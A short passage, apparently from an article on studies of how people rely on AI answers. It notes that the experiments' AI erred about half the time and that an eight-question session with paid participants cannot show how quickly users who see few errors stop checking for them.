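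In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong about half the time. Consumer products are usually more accurate, and OpenAI has observed that users who see few errors may stop looking for them. An eight-question session with paid participants who expect to judge the answers cannot show how quickly that happens.
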